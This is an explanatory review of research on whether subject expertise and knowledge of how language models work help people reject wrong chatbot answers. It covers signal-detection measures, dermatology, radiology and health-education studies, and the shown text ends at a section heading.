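# Subject Expertise and AI Literacy as Safeguards Against Wrong Chatbot Answers

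## What it means to accept a wrong answer, and how studies measure it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. They answer almost any question in fluent, confident prose. Some of those answers are wrong, and people accept many of the wrong ones. Researchers and teachers commonly propose subject knowledge as protection, since it might let a doctor see the mistake in a chatbot's diagnosis. They also propose knowledge of how language models produce answers and where they tend to fail. Whether either kind of knowledge protects people depends a good deal on what counts as protection, and studies measure it in several ways.

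In June 2024 Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people think aloud while they used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. One puzzle was to work out how many grains of rice go on the last square of a Go board if the first square holds one grain and each square after it holds twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT's answer was wrong because it was based on the wrong board size. A participant who used chatbots every day judged it correct, and noticed the error and got the right answer only after checking sources.

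A Go player would probably have caught the mistake at once. Somebody who knew that a language model can build a tidy derivation on a false premise might at least have thought to look up the board. The participant had neither advantage, and was in ordinary company. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks, and in 9 of those 13 the participants ended up agreeing with it. When the first response was right, which happened 34 times, they disagreed once. (Kim and colleagues offer these counts only as context, since the sample is tiny.)

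### Subject knowledge and AI literacy

Subject knowledge, which much of the literature calls domain expertise, is knowledge of the field a question belongs to, whether it comes from training, practice or study. Researchers may judge it by a person's profession or years of practice, or by their unaided answers, meaning those given without seeing the AI's. These measures can identify different people as experts. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets on people who received advice from an AI system. One dataset defined an expert as anyone with at least five years of experience in performing colonoscopies. For part of their analysis, however, Berger and colleagues ignored credentials and sorted people into thirds by how often they were right without the AI. A person can also know a field without knowing the answer to a given question. A cardiologist,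 for example, has years of medical training but may be unable to identify a particular skin lesion.

AI literacy is a looser idea that covers knowledge of how language models work, where they fail and how to use them. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) takes its definition from Long and Magerko (2020), who described a set of competencies for understanding how AI functions, evaluating it critically and working with it effectively. It also borrows four dimensions from Ng and colleagues (2021): knowing and understanding AI, using it, evaluating it, and ethics. These descriptions are so broad that two people could both count as AI-literate with little overlap in what they know or can do. For catching wrong answers, at least four parts of AI literacy need to be considered separately.

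AI literacy includes knowing how models work, for example that a model builds its reply piece by piece from patterns in its training text. It also includes the more practical knowledge of where models fail. One test question in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) asks people to find the false statement among four. The false statement is that language models are generally dependable sources of indisputable facts, and one of the true statements is that they can produce inaccurate information in a confident tone. A third part of AI literacy is skill in use, such as asking for sources or working out what caused a strange reply. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) compares tests that mostly ask people to remember and understand facts about AI with a test that presents a workplace scenario and asks what caused a problem or how to fix it. Scores on the scenario test correlated well with performance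 in a practical competition.

Experience using language models is different from knowledge of them. Kim and colleagues recorded the two separately and found that they did not always match, even among only 16 people. One self-described expert on language models never used them, while another participant used them daily with only a vague idea of what they are. Kim and colleagues also moved two people to a different knowledge category because their survey answers did not fit the experience they described, which suggests that such answers may not be fully reliable.

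That warning matters because many studies let people rate themselves. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of the available measures, pooled three correlations between self-rated and tested literacy and got r = .055, with an interval that includes zero. All three come from a single research programme, so the figure is not an estimate for people in general, but it gives no grounds for replacing a test with a questionnaire. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) likewise found that students' self-ratings predicted neither how they managed their use of a language model nor how well they did on the task, though nobody had formally validated the questionnaire for that age group.

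Some questionnaires also measure trust, which is close to what researchers want to predict when they ask who accepts wrong answers. The one in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) asks people how expert they are, how often they use language models, how confident they feel, and whether they agree with the statement "Generally, I trust GenAI/LLM". A score that includes trust could correlate with accepting wrong answers regardless of what people know.

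### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Under-reliance is rejecting an AI answer that is right. Some definitions of over-reliance also include letting a machine make a decision it should not make, but experiments mostly study people accepting wrong answers.

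Both words describe what a person does. Trust is an attitude, and it doesn't always match behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may also rely on a system to save time or effort. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other available evidence, is one of several causes of over-reliance. The participant with the Go board may not have had this bias, because this person could not answer the question and had no evidence against a reply that looked fine. A much better example of automation bias is a radiologist who sees a tumour on a scan but drops the finding because the software marked the scan as clear.

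Information about the subject, or a way of getting it, could help someone who cannot see a chatbot's error. More information may change little for someone who sees the error and defers anyway, because that person already has what they need to reject the answer.

### The answer-advice-answer experiment

Most experiments on these questions are adapted from research on how people take advice from each other, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides. In the AI version, the participant answers unaided, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this sequence or a longer one. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people or online crowd workers, so there is little evidence about experts.

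*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a typical experiment. It gave 400 online participants two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars in which they had to estimate the number of beans. Participants answered alone, read advice that GPT-4o had generated beforehand, and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers at both stages. Half the advice on the LSAT questions was wrong. Participants got 36.0% of those questions right alone and 46.1% right after reading the advice. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. If participants had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the model had given it, they would have scored 62.1%.

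A good chatbot may not make enough mistakes to study, so researchers often use planted errors, which are wrong AI answers they wrote or selected on purpose. For a second experiment, with 308 participants, Kim and colleagues took questions with two possible answers and asked ChatGPT to explain why the wrong one was correct. They presented these explanations as the work of an AI system called Theta. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves in this way. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the answers that came with these three, compared with 83.3% when the wrong explanation was consistent.

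In that experiment, people saw Theta's response together with the question, so they gave no unaided answer. Bo and colleagues asked for an answer first because people who see the advice at once may not engage with the problem, which can artificially increase over-reliance. But plenty of people do ask a chatbot first and think afterwards. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, proposes that well-calibrated doctors form their own hypotheses before they consult the system. The answer-advice-answer experiment imposes that habit on everyone, so it may understate how often people outside the laboratory accept wrong answers.

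Whatever the sequence, each AI answer is right or wrong and the person accepts or rejects it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI answer is right** | correct acceptance | under-reliance |
| **AI answer is wrong** | over-reliance | correct rejection |

Studies disagree about how to count cases in which a person's unaided answer was already wrong and the AI makes the same mistake. The traditional count, as Raees and Papangelis describe it, treats these cases as over-reliance. A newer scheme by Schemmer and colleagues leaves them out because nothing shows that the advice had any effect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes the same disagreement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which uses the newer scheme's measures, counts as over-reliance only cases in which people start out right and switch to the AI's wrong answer.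 Bo and colleagues keep every case in which the first answer and the advice differ, even if both are wrong.

The traditional count can make experts seem better at resisting wrong advice when they are not. Suppose a novice and an expert each answer 100 yes-or-no questions on which the AI is wrong. Alone, the novice would get 50 right and the expert 90. Both keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, and both switch to the AI's answer half the time when it disagrees. The novice ends up with 75 wrong answers and the expert with 55. By the traditional count, the expert over-relies much less, even though both gave up right answers at the same rate.

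All of these counts also require an answer that is plainly right or wrong and a moment at which the person accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that ordinary conversations with chatbots often have neither. A reply may be partly right, a user may use one paragraph and drop the next, and the influence may build up over ten exchanges. They suggest tracking how much of the model's text remains in the user's own writing, or whether the user reached their goal. Short factual questions are easier to score, and most of the evidence on wrong answers comes from tasks with a checkable result.

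### Discrimination and acceptance threshold

A person can accept fewer wrong AI answers for two reasons. Their discrimination, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, may have improved. Alternatively, their acceptance threshold, or readiness to accept any AI answer, may have changed. Someone who becomes more suspicious of all answers will accept fewer wrong ones but also fewer correct ones.

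Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, pulls the two apart. Berger and colleagues apply it to AI advice. Let H be the share of right AI answers that a person accepts and F the share of wrong ones. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a share into a position on the bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

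c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

In one model of this, every AI answer seems more or less plausible to the person. Plausibility follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but the curves overlap, and the person accepts any answer above some cut-off. The discrimination measure d' is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The number c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting answers, and a positive c means that they lean towards rejecting them. The model assumes that both curves are equally wide. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) states this assumption, but it may not hold for real plausibility judgements.

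The formula also fails for somebody who accepts every right answer, because z is infinite at a share of 0 or 1. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measures how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction, adding half a case to the numerator and one case to the denominator. A person who accepts four wrong answers out of four then gets a rate of 90%. Each participant in Kim and colleagues' experiment saw only four wrong answers, and with so few, a d' for a single person is very rough.

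An invented example shows why the separation matters. At baseline, a person accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. A person who becomes better at telling them apart still accepts 90% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones. A person who only becomes warier accepts 80% of right answers and 33% of wrong ones. The last two columns count misjudged answers, both right ones rejected and wrong ones accepted.

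| Judge | H | F | d' | c | Misjudged per 100, AI right 90 times | Misjudged per 100, AI right 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 14 | 30 |
| Sharper | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 12 | 20 |
| Warier | 80% | 33% | 1.28 | −0.20 | about 21 | about 27 |

Over-reliance falls by nearly the same amount for both judges, from 50% to 30% for the sharper judge and to 33% for the warier one. But the warier judge is no better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, and d' is still 1.28. When the AI is right 90 times in 100, this judge accepts about 3 of the 10 wrong answers and rejects 18 of the 90 correct ones, making about 21 mistakes compared with 14 at baseline. So a fall in over-reliance does not by itself show better judgement. It may still be worth having if accepting a wrong answer can kill a patient and rejecting a correct one wastes ten minutes.

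The last column is there because many experiments make the AI wrong half the time. Under those conditions, the warier judge makes fewer mistakes than the baseline, but this advantage disappears once the AI is right more than about 63% of the time. Training that only made people suspicious could therefore raise their accuracy in the laboratory and lower it with a chatbot that is usually right.

Bo and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. They tested three changes to the advice. On the law questions, highlighting the words the model was unsure of and leaving people to infer the final answer both helped them resist wrong advice. Both changes also seemed to make people follow less of the right advice, though that drop was not statistically significant. A plain disclaimer did better, but only on the law questions. Their summary measure is the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice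 followed, which wariness alone can raise. In the invented example, it rises from 1.8 at baseline to 2.4 for the warier judge. The stronger evidence for the disclaimer is that over-reliance and under-reliance both fell.

Measured values of d' can be low. In experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, participants accepted 93% of a chatbot's correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, Gizmodo reports. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes three studies with more than 1,300 people and nearly 10,000 trials. The acceptance rates give a d' of about 0.63 and a c of about −1.16, meaning that participants discriminated weakly between right and wrong answers and leaned strongly toward accepting both. Kim and colleagues' participants agreed with 78.2% of right answers and 82.8% of wrong ones when the answers came with an explanation but no sources. Those rates make d' slightly negative, but Kim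 and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong.

In Berger and colleagues' datasets, when the AI contradicted people's own answer, they adopted 34% of its right advice and 20% of its wrong advice. This gives a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which indicates reluctance to accept advice rather than the ready acceptance seen earlier. Much of this difference may come from how acceptance was counted, because these figures cover only cases where the AI disagreed with an answer people had already chosen. In several of the datasets, the advice also came from systems that sort cases into categories, such as genuine and deceptive hotel reviews, rather than from a chatbot in conversation.

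Subject expertise and AI literacy should affect d' and c differently. Someone who knows the subject can check an answer against what they already know, which should raise d'. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so on its own it can only change c. Knowing where models tend to fail might also raise d', provided the person can recognise those cases when they arise.

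## The view that subject knowledge protects

People who expect subject knowledge to protect against wrong AI answers usually argue that an expert already has some idea of the answer before reading the AI's. A doctor who looks at a rash forms at least a rough idea of what it is. If the AI then names a different disease, the disagreement gives the doctor a reason to look again. Someone without medical training has no diagnosis of their own to compare with the AI's.

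In Zewe's August 2026 MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Orson Xu of Columbia University says that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their own ...". A non-expert may instead use the AI's explanation to form an initial opinion.

The difference matters most when the AI gives reasons. Suppose it labels a harmless mole as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and explains that one half of the mole does not match the other. A physician can check whether the halves really differ, and also knows that some harmless moles are lopsided. A lay person may first learn from the explanation that asymmetry is a warning sign, and will probably see some when they look again. Xu says in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI, that people with less experience may treat the explanation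 itself as evidence for the diagnosis.

If this account is right, a persuasive explanation should sway novices more than experts. Experts should also lose some of their advantage when they see the AI's answer before they have thought about the case.

The idea that subject knowledge protects users is older than chatbots. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020), experts and novices reviewed the output of an image classifier. Novices over-relied on it because they lacked the knowledge to detect its errors. Experts who saw errors early developed a lasting distrust of the system. In *The Effects of Domain Knowledge on Trust in Explainable AI and Task Performance* (2022), Dikmen and Burns had lay people make investments with an AI assistant and gave some of them access to expert knowledge about lending. Those with the extra knowledge trusted the assistant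 less and relied on it less when it was wrong, but their investments did no better overall.

### Lay people and wrong skin diagnoses

Much of the recent evidence comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint on two experiments from 2024. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 under a different title.

In the experiment with lay people, 623 participants each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole. They first had a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma and some practice questions, so they knew a little about the subject. An image classifier, an AI system that sorts pictures into categories, diagnosed every photograph. The mistakes were the classifier's own, but Xu and colleagues selected the images so that everyone saw ten right diagnoses and two wrong ones.

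Xu and colleagues randomly assigned what participants saw with the classifier's diagnosis. Some saw only the classifier's confidence in it. Others saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the classifier, or similar pictures with the same diagnosis. The rest read a short list of reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The researchers had given GPT-4V the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain that diagnosis.

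Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help. It improved when the AI was right and fell when the AI was wrong.

| What came with the AI's diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

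Gains and losses both grow from the top row of the table to the bottom, as they would if people's threshold for accepting the AI's diagnosis were falling. The more persuasive the material, the more readily people accepted the diagnosis, whether or not it was correct. The table shows no evidence that any of the explanations helped people tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

The language model's explanations still gave the best overall result, because the AI was right on ten of the twelve images. If the gains and losses stayed the same at other error rates, the explanations would give better results than the diagnosis alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Being easily persuaded may therefore be useful on average for a lay person with a good AI system, though it is a poor safeguard against wrong answers.

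The difference between 21.1 and 14.6 points is also less certain than it looks. On the images the AI got wrong, Xu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the effects of the language model's explanations and the bare diagnosis (p = 0.108). The explanations did widen the gap between the effects of right and wrong diagnoses by a statistically significant amount. This supports the claim that explanations made lay people follow the AI more, but it's weaker evidence of how much extra harm they did when the AI was wrong.

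Some details fit the idea that novices base their opinion on the explanation. The language model rarely described features that were absent from the picture. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the language model matched the mole's real irregularities to the standard warning signs. A lay person who checked the picture would have found roughly what the explanation described. Three dermatologists also rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the dermatologists rated its explanation poorly, lay people gained more from the language model's text than from heat maps or sets of similar pictures, so they apparently found even poorly rated text convincing.

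### Physicians, who had few right answers to lose

The other experiment had 153 primary care physicians, who had been in practice for an average of six years. They also saw 12 photographs, but had to type up to three possible diagnoses for each, with autocomplete suggestions from a list of 445 skin diseases. Most photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a rare skin lymphoma. The AI was right on about 9.5 of the 12 cases on average.

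Xu and colleagues found that wrong AI diagnoses had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy. The estimated changes ranged from 0 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the kind of explanation, and none was statistically significant. Overall, the share of cases in which the physicians' first-listed diagnosis was right rose by 21.5 points with the AI's help.

The supplement to the preprint reports a result that is consistent with the main text, but misleadingly describes it as a significant drop in physicians' performance when the AI was wrong. The reported figure, −0.349, is the change on AI-wrong cases *relative to* the change on AI-right cases. A gain of about 33 points with right diagnoses and a loss of about 2 with wrong ones would produce this figure, as well as the overall gain of 25.8 points that Xu and colleagues found for physicians who saw only the diagnosis.

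A much bigger problem is that the physicians were rarely right without the AI. Their first-listed diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was correct in 16.1%. Lay people started from 69.7% on their easier task, so their accuracy could fall much further.

About half of the physicians (76) answered before they saw the AI's diagnosis. At 2.5 wrong AI diagnoses each, they saw about 190 in total. If they were as accurate on these cases as on the rest, their first answer was right in about 22, or five or six for each kind of explanation. The lay people who answered first had more than 400 right first answers that a wrong AI diagnosis could have led them to change. Physicians may well be hard to mislead, but this task gave them few opportunities to show it.

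Accuracy also misses some over-reliance. Suppose a photograph shows Lyme disease, a physician types ringworm, and the AI suggests eczema. If the physician switches to eczema, they have accepted a wrong AI answer, but their accuracy doesn't change because both diagnoses are wrong. Lay people had only two options, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong AI was right and could not make this kind of switch. Xu and colleagues scored whether the physicians' diagnoses were correct, which doesn't measure how often they adopted the AI's wrong ones.

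The low starting accuracy is also a problem for the account of how expertise works. Experts are supposed to compare the AI's answer with their own, but these physicians' first answers were wrong nearly nine times out of ten, so the comparison would often lead them to reject good advice. They do seem to have passed over much of it, since their overall accuracy implies that they listed the AI's diagnosis first only about 40% of the time when it was right. They included it somewhere among their three diagnoses in roughly 70% of those cases. Some of what looks like resistance to errors may therefore be caution about all advice.

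One reasonable reply is that a physician may know enough to reject the AI's diagnosis without being able to name the right one. That physician would be protected from the AI's mistake but still score zero. The accuracy figures neither confirm this possibility nor rule it out.

Another result suggests that the physicians engaged with what they read. Among those who saw the language model's explanations, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.494, compared with 0.084 without the AI. Xu and colleagues think that caution towards the explanations made physicians consider the cases more carefully, although the study did not record anyone's reasoning. Adding explanations did not noticeably help physicians reach the right diagnosis. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with explanations and by 25.8 points with the diagnosis alone, a difference that was not significant.

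### What the medical students add

Xu and colleagues could not compare lay people and physicians directly because the two groups did different tasks, so they recruited 320 medical students to do the physicians' task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise itself makes people more careful.

The study's main measure is the share of "deferential" participants, who gave right answers only when the AI was right. After adjustment for age, experience and other characteristics, this share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants with more knowledge of skin disease.

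This comparison accounts for the difference between the tasks but not for the shortage of right answers, because the definition of a deferential participant does not separate deferring to the AI from not knowing the answer. Suppose a physician recognizes every AI mistake and then relies on their own diagnosis, which is right 11.5% of the time. With two or three AI-wrong cases, this physician would get all of them wrong about 74% of the time and so count as deferential. A student who recognized the AI's mistakes equally well, but whose own diagnosis was right only 8% of the time, would count as deferential about 81% of the time. That 7-point gap is as large as the one Xu and colleagues found, even though neither hypothetical participant ever deferred to a wrong answer.

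The same problem affects another finding that seems to support the view. Among lay people, deferential participants started with an accuracy of 65.8% and the others with 72.5%. Zewe reports this as a sign that the people who do worst alone are the most likely to follow the AI. That may be true, but the definition of "deferential" could by itself account for much of the gap. Lay people avoided the label only if they finished with at least one of the two AI-wrong images right, and most who did so had probably judged it correctly from the start. On a set of twelve, one image is worth 8.3 points of accuracy.

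Xu and colleagues write that students relied on the AI more than physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. If so, the students had a lower threshold for accepting its answers, and it remains unclear whether the physicians were any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Columbia DBMI goes further than the data allow when it says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". In the regression that covers students and physicians, people with 10 to 20 years of experience were less often deferential than those with 1 to 3 years, but people with 5 to 10 years or more than 20 were not clearly different from the 1-to-3-year group. Few participants can have had more than 20 years of experience, so that estimate is very uncertain. Slight familiarity with a subject may not help. Lay people who reported experience with skin disease were 13.5 points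 more likely to be deferential than those who reported none, and their accuracy was no higher, though such experience could simply mean having had eczema, which doesn't teach anyone to recognise melanoma.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

If experts catch errors by comparing the AI's answer with their own, they need an answer of their own. Xu and colleagues tested this by varying when participants saw the AI's diagnosis. In each experiment, half of the participants diagnosed the photograph, then saw the AI's diagnosis and answered again. The other half saw the AI's diagnosis together with the photograph, answered, and answered again after the AI's diagnosis had disappeared from the screen.

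Seeing the AI first made no significant difference to overall accuracy by the second answer, for lay people or physicians, but it was associated with more deference in most comparisons. The share of lay people who deferred was 8.4 percentage points higher on average. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, with the language model's explanations. Columbia DBMI calls the effect of order a weak point in the protection expertise gives, and Xu describes physicians' deference to explanations they saw first as particularly strong.

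The increase among lay people was not significant once Xu and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, and the supplement reports no significant effect of order on deference among physicians. The 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each, so an increase of 19 percentage points amounts to three or four physicians. The measure also does not distinguish deference from ignorance.

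The result is in the direction the theory predicts, and a study with more physicians might confirm it. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, much as Sánchez does. That seems sensible and takes little effort, though it would help most where the clinician's first diagnosis is usually right.

### Radiology residents and wrong risk estimates

A small experiment on breast imaging avoids some of the problems of the dermatology study. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave the same 15 cases to 20 radiology residents, qualified doctors training to become radiologists. Ten were in their first three years. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had all completed a period of work in breast radiology.

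The residents read written cases about invented patients and saw no images. ChatGPT wrote the cases, each with a medical history and a description of the mammogram or ultrasound, and two radiologists checked and corrected them. Every case included an AI estimate of the cancer risk and a short interpretation of it. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with a deliberately wrong estimate that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. Residents saw one of the two versions at random.

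For each case, the residents chose a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast imaging, and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. They also rated their confidence in the AI's estimate from 1 to 5.

| | Early residents, AI right | Early residents, AI wrong | Advanced residents, AI right | Advanced residents, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right BI-RADS category | 57.3% | 38.7% | 88.0% | 85.3% |
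| Right recommendation | 77.3% | 45.3% | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Median confidence in the estimate | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The gap between the groups was especially large for cancers. When the AI wrongly gave a reassuring estimate, early residents' recommendations were right in 48% of the malignant cases, down from 92% with a correct estimate. Advanced residents were right in 88% with a correct estimate and 96% with a wrong one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

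Dusunceli Atman and colleagues put the odds of an advanced resident following a wrong estimate at 0.09 times those of an early resident. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If early residents followed wrong estimates half the time, a ratio of 0.09 would mean that advanced residents followed them about 8% of the time. With only 20 residents, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.30. In this example that would be 3% to 23%, which is a substantial advantage even at the upper end.

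These results are better evidence for the view than the physicians' results in dermatology. Both groups of residents worked on the same cases, and the advanced residents knew enough to have many right answers that wrong estimates could have led them to abandon. The confidence ratings are especially useful because they help show whether residents could tell correct estimates from wrong ones. Advanced residents had more confidence than early residents in the correct estimates and much less in the wrong ones, whereas general suspicion of AI would have lowered their confidence in both.

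It is harder to say how much harm the wrong estimates did, because nobody judged a case without an AI estimate. Early residents' recommendations were right 77.3% of the time with correct estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. The wrong estimates caused most of that gap if these residents would have been right 75% of the time on their own, but the correct estimates caused most of it if they would have been right only 50% of the time. Advanced residents' odds of a correct recommendation were 2.85 times those of early residents when the AI was right and about 10 times when it was wrong. So part of their advantage came from knowing more about breast imaging, and part appeared only when the AI was wrong.

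The task also favoured people with training. The reports described the relevant findings in words, so an advanced resident could apply the rules for interpreting them without spotting anything on a scan. The planted errors were large, and an estimate off by only ten points would be harder to notice, though it would usually matter less. The two groups differed in general seniority as well as in their knowledge of breast imaging, and seniority is one of several other possible explanations for an expert advantage.

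Dusunceli Atman and colleagues themselves doubt that training is a sufficient safeguard. They cite a mammography experiment in which wrong AI suggestions lowered the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience, and they note that confident senior clinicians may dismiss a correct AI warning. Their own data give another reason for doubt. In 93 of the 150 judgements made with a wrong AI estimate, the resident chose the right BI-RADS category, but in about 18 of those 93, the resident still recommended the patient care that the wrong estimate implied.

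## The view that understanding language models protects

Nobody is an expert in everything they ask about, and people often turn to a chatbot because they don't know the subject. A radiology resident who can spot a wrong cancer-risk estimate has no such advantage when asking about a rental contract. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) cites an Australian survey in which about one adult in ten had asked ChatGPT a health question in the first half of 2024. More than half of those had asked something that would normally need a clinician, such as a diagnosis. Few of them can have had the medical knowledge to judge the reply.

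They could all learn how chatbots go wrong. That knowledge would help with both health and legal questions, so it is the one safeguard that could work across subjects. It is also much faster to acquire than expertise. A radiologist trains for years, while the lessons that researchers have tested take between a few minutes and two hours.

Governments already act on this view. From February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act required organisations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had a "sufficient" level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the article, and since 27 July 2026 these organisations have had to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

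Other countries rely on courses more than on legal duties. Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) reports that Britain and its industry partners aim to train 10 million workers by 2030 and that Beijing enrolled about 1.8 million school students in AI courses in 2025. Such programmes aim to make people more productive as well as to protect them from wrong answers. Interface proposes that anyone who must use AI at work should learn where their systems fail and how to verify the output.

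### How a lesson could stop someone accepting a wrong answer

Ayre and colleagues give "What is gout?" and "Should my uncle use corticosteroids to treat gout?" as examples of questions a person might ask ChatGPT. AI literacy can protect this person only if several things happen in order.

1. The person expects that a wrong reply may read just as smoothly as a right one.
2. They know which requests invite errors. The question about the uncle does, because a good answer depends on his other illnesses and medicines, which the question leaves out.
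3. They notice, while typing, that their own question is of this kind.
4. They do something about it, such as asking again with the missing details, looking for a reliable source or calling a doctor.

Expecting errors, on its own, only makes people warier. Recognising a risky request also tells them where to look.

An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 5 of the 80 ordinary ones and 10 of the 20 risky ones wrong. The user has time to check 20 answers, and checking a wrong answer always exposes the mistake. Checking 20 answers at random would expose 3 of the 15 mistakes on average, while checking the 20 risky ones would expose 10. To do this, the user needs to recognise a risky question and have somewhere to check the answer, but doesn't need to know any of the subjects.

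This claim is more modest than the one people make for subject knowledge. A dermatologist may see that a diagnosis is wrong, while an AI-literate patient only knows that the answer is worth checking. But the patient could also recognize that an answer about a pension is worth checking, where the dermatologist's training is no help.

### Which health questions people say they would ask

Ayre and colleagues tested whether a very short lesson can teach people to tell risky questions from safer ones. In late 2024 they recruited Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the past six months and had no university education. They randomly assigned participants to watch an animation lasting 3 minutes and 40 seconds, look through seven images with the same content, or look at an unrelated infographic on healthy eating. The analysis covers 592 people.

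Afterwards, participants read seven scenarios and rated each from 1 (would definitely avoid asking ChatGPT) to 5 (would definitely try it). Four scenarios involved general tasks such as learning about an illness, which Ayre and colleagues classed as lower-risk. The three higher-risk scenarios involved advice on a specific treatment, the meaning of a blood test result, and whether to see a doctor about symptoms.

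| | Animation | Images | Healthy-eating infographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1 to 5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

Both lessons lowered trust in ChatGPT. They also made participants less willing to ask it higher-risk questions, but did not change their willingness to ask lower-risk ones, which should also have fallen if the lessons had merely made people suspicious. With the animation, willingness to ask higher-risk questions fell by 0.7 points, or about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a lesson of under four minutes. Ayre and colleagues assigned people at random, so the lesson very probably caused the drop.

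The result is weaker evidence of judgement, because the lessons told people which kinds of question to avoid, the images gave examples, and participants answered immediately afterwards. They had to apply the advice to new scenarios, but their answers may mainly show that they remembered it.

Participants in the trial didn't ask ChatGPT any questions, so it has no data on whether people accept fewer wrong answers. Ayre and colleagues measured intentions and trust, and they warn that a change in intentions may not carry over to behaviour. The protection also differs from that in the gout example, because people who don't ask a question avoid a wrong answer but also miss a right one. Whether they are better off depends on how often ChatGPT would have been wrong and on what they do instead. Someone with chest pain is probably safer avoiding the chatbot if they call a doctor, but may not be if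 they do nothing.

Such lessons can also go out of date. Ayre and colleagues based theirs on what ChatGPT could do between November 2023 and May 2024. They note that it has since become able to include real sources in its answers, which removes some of the limits they taught people about, though users still have to judge the sources.

### Learning where a model fails

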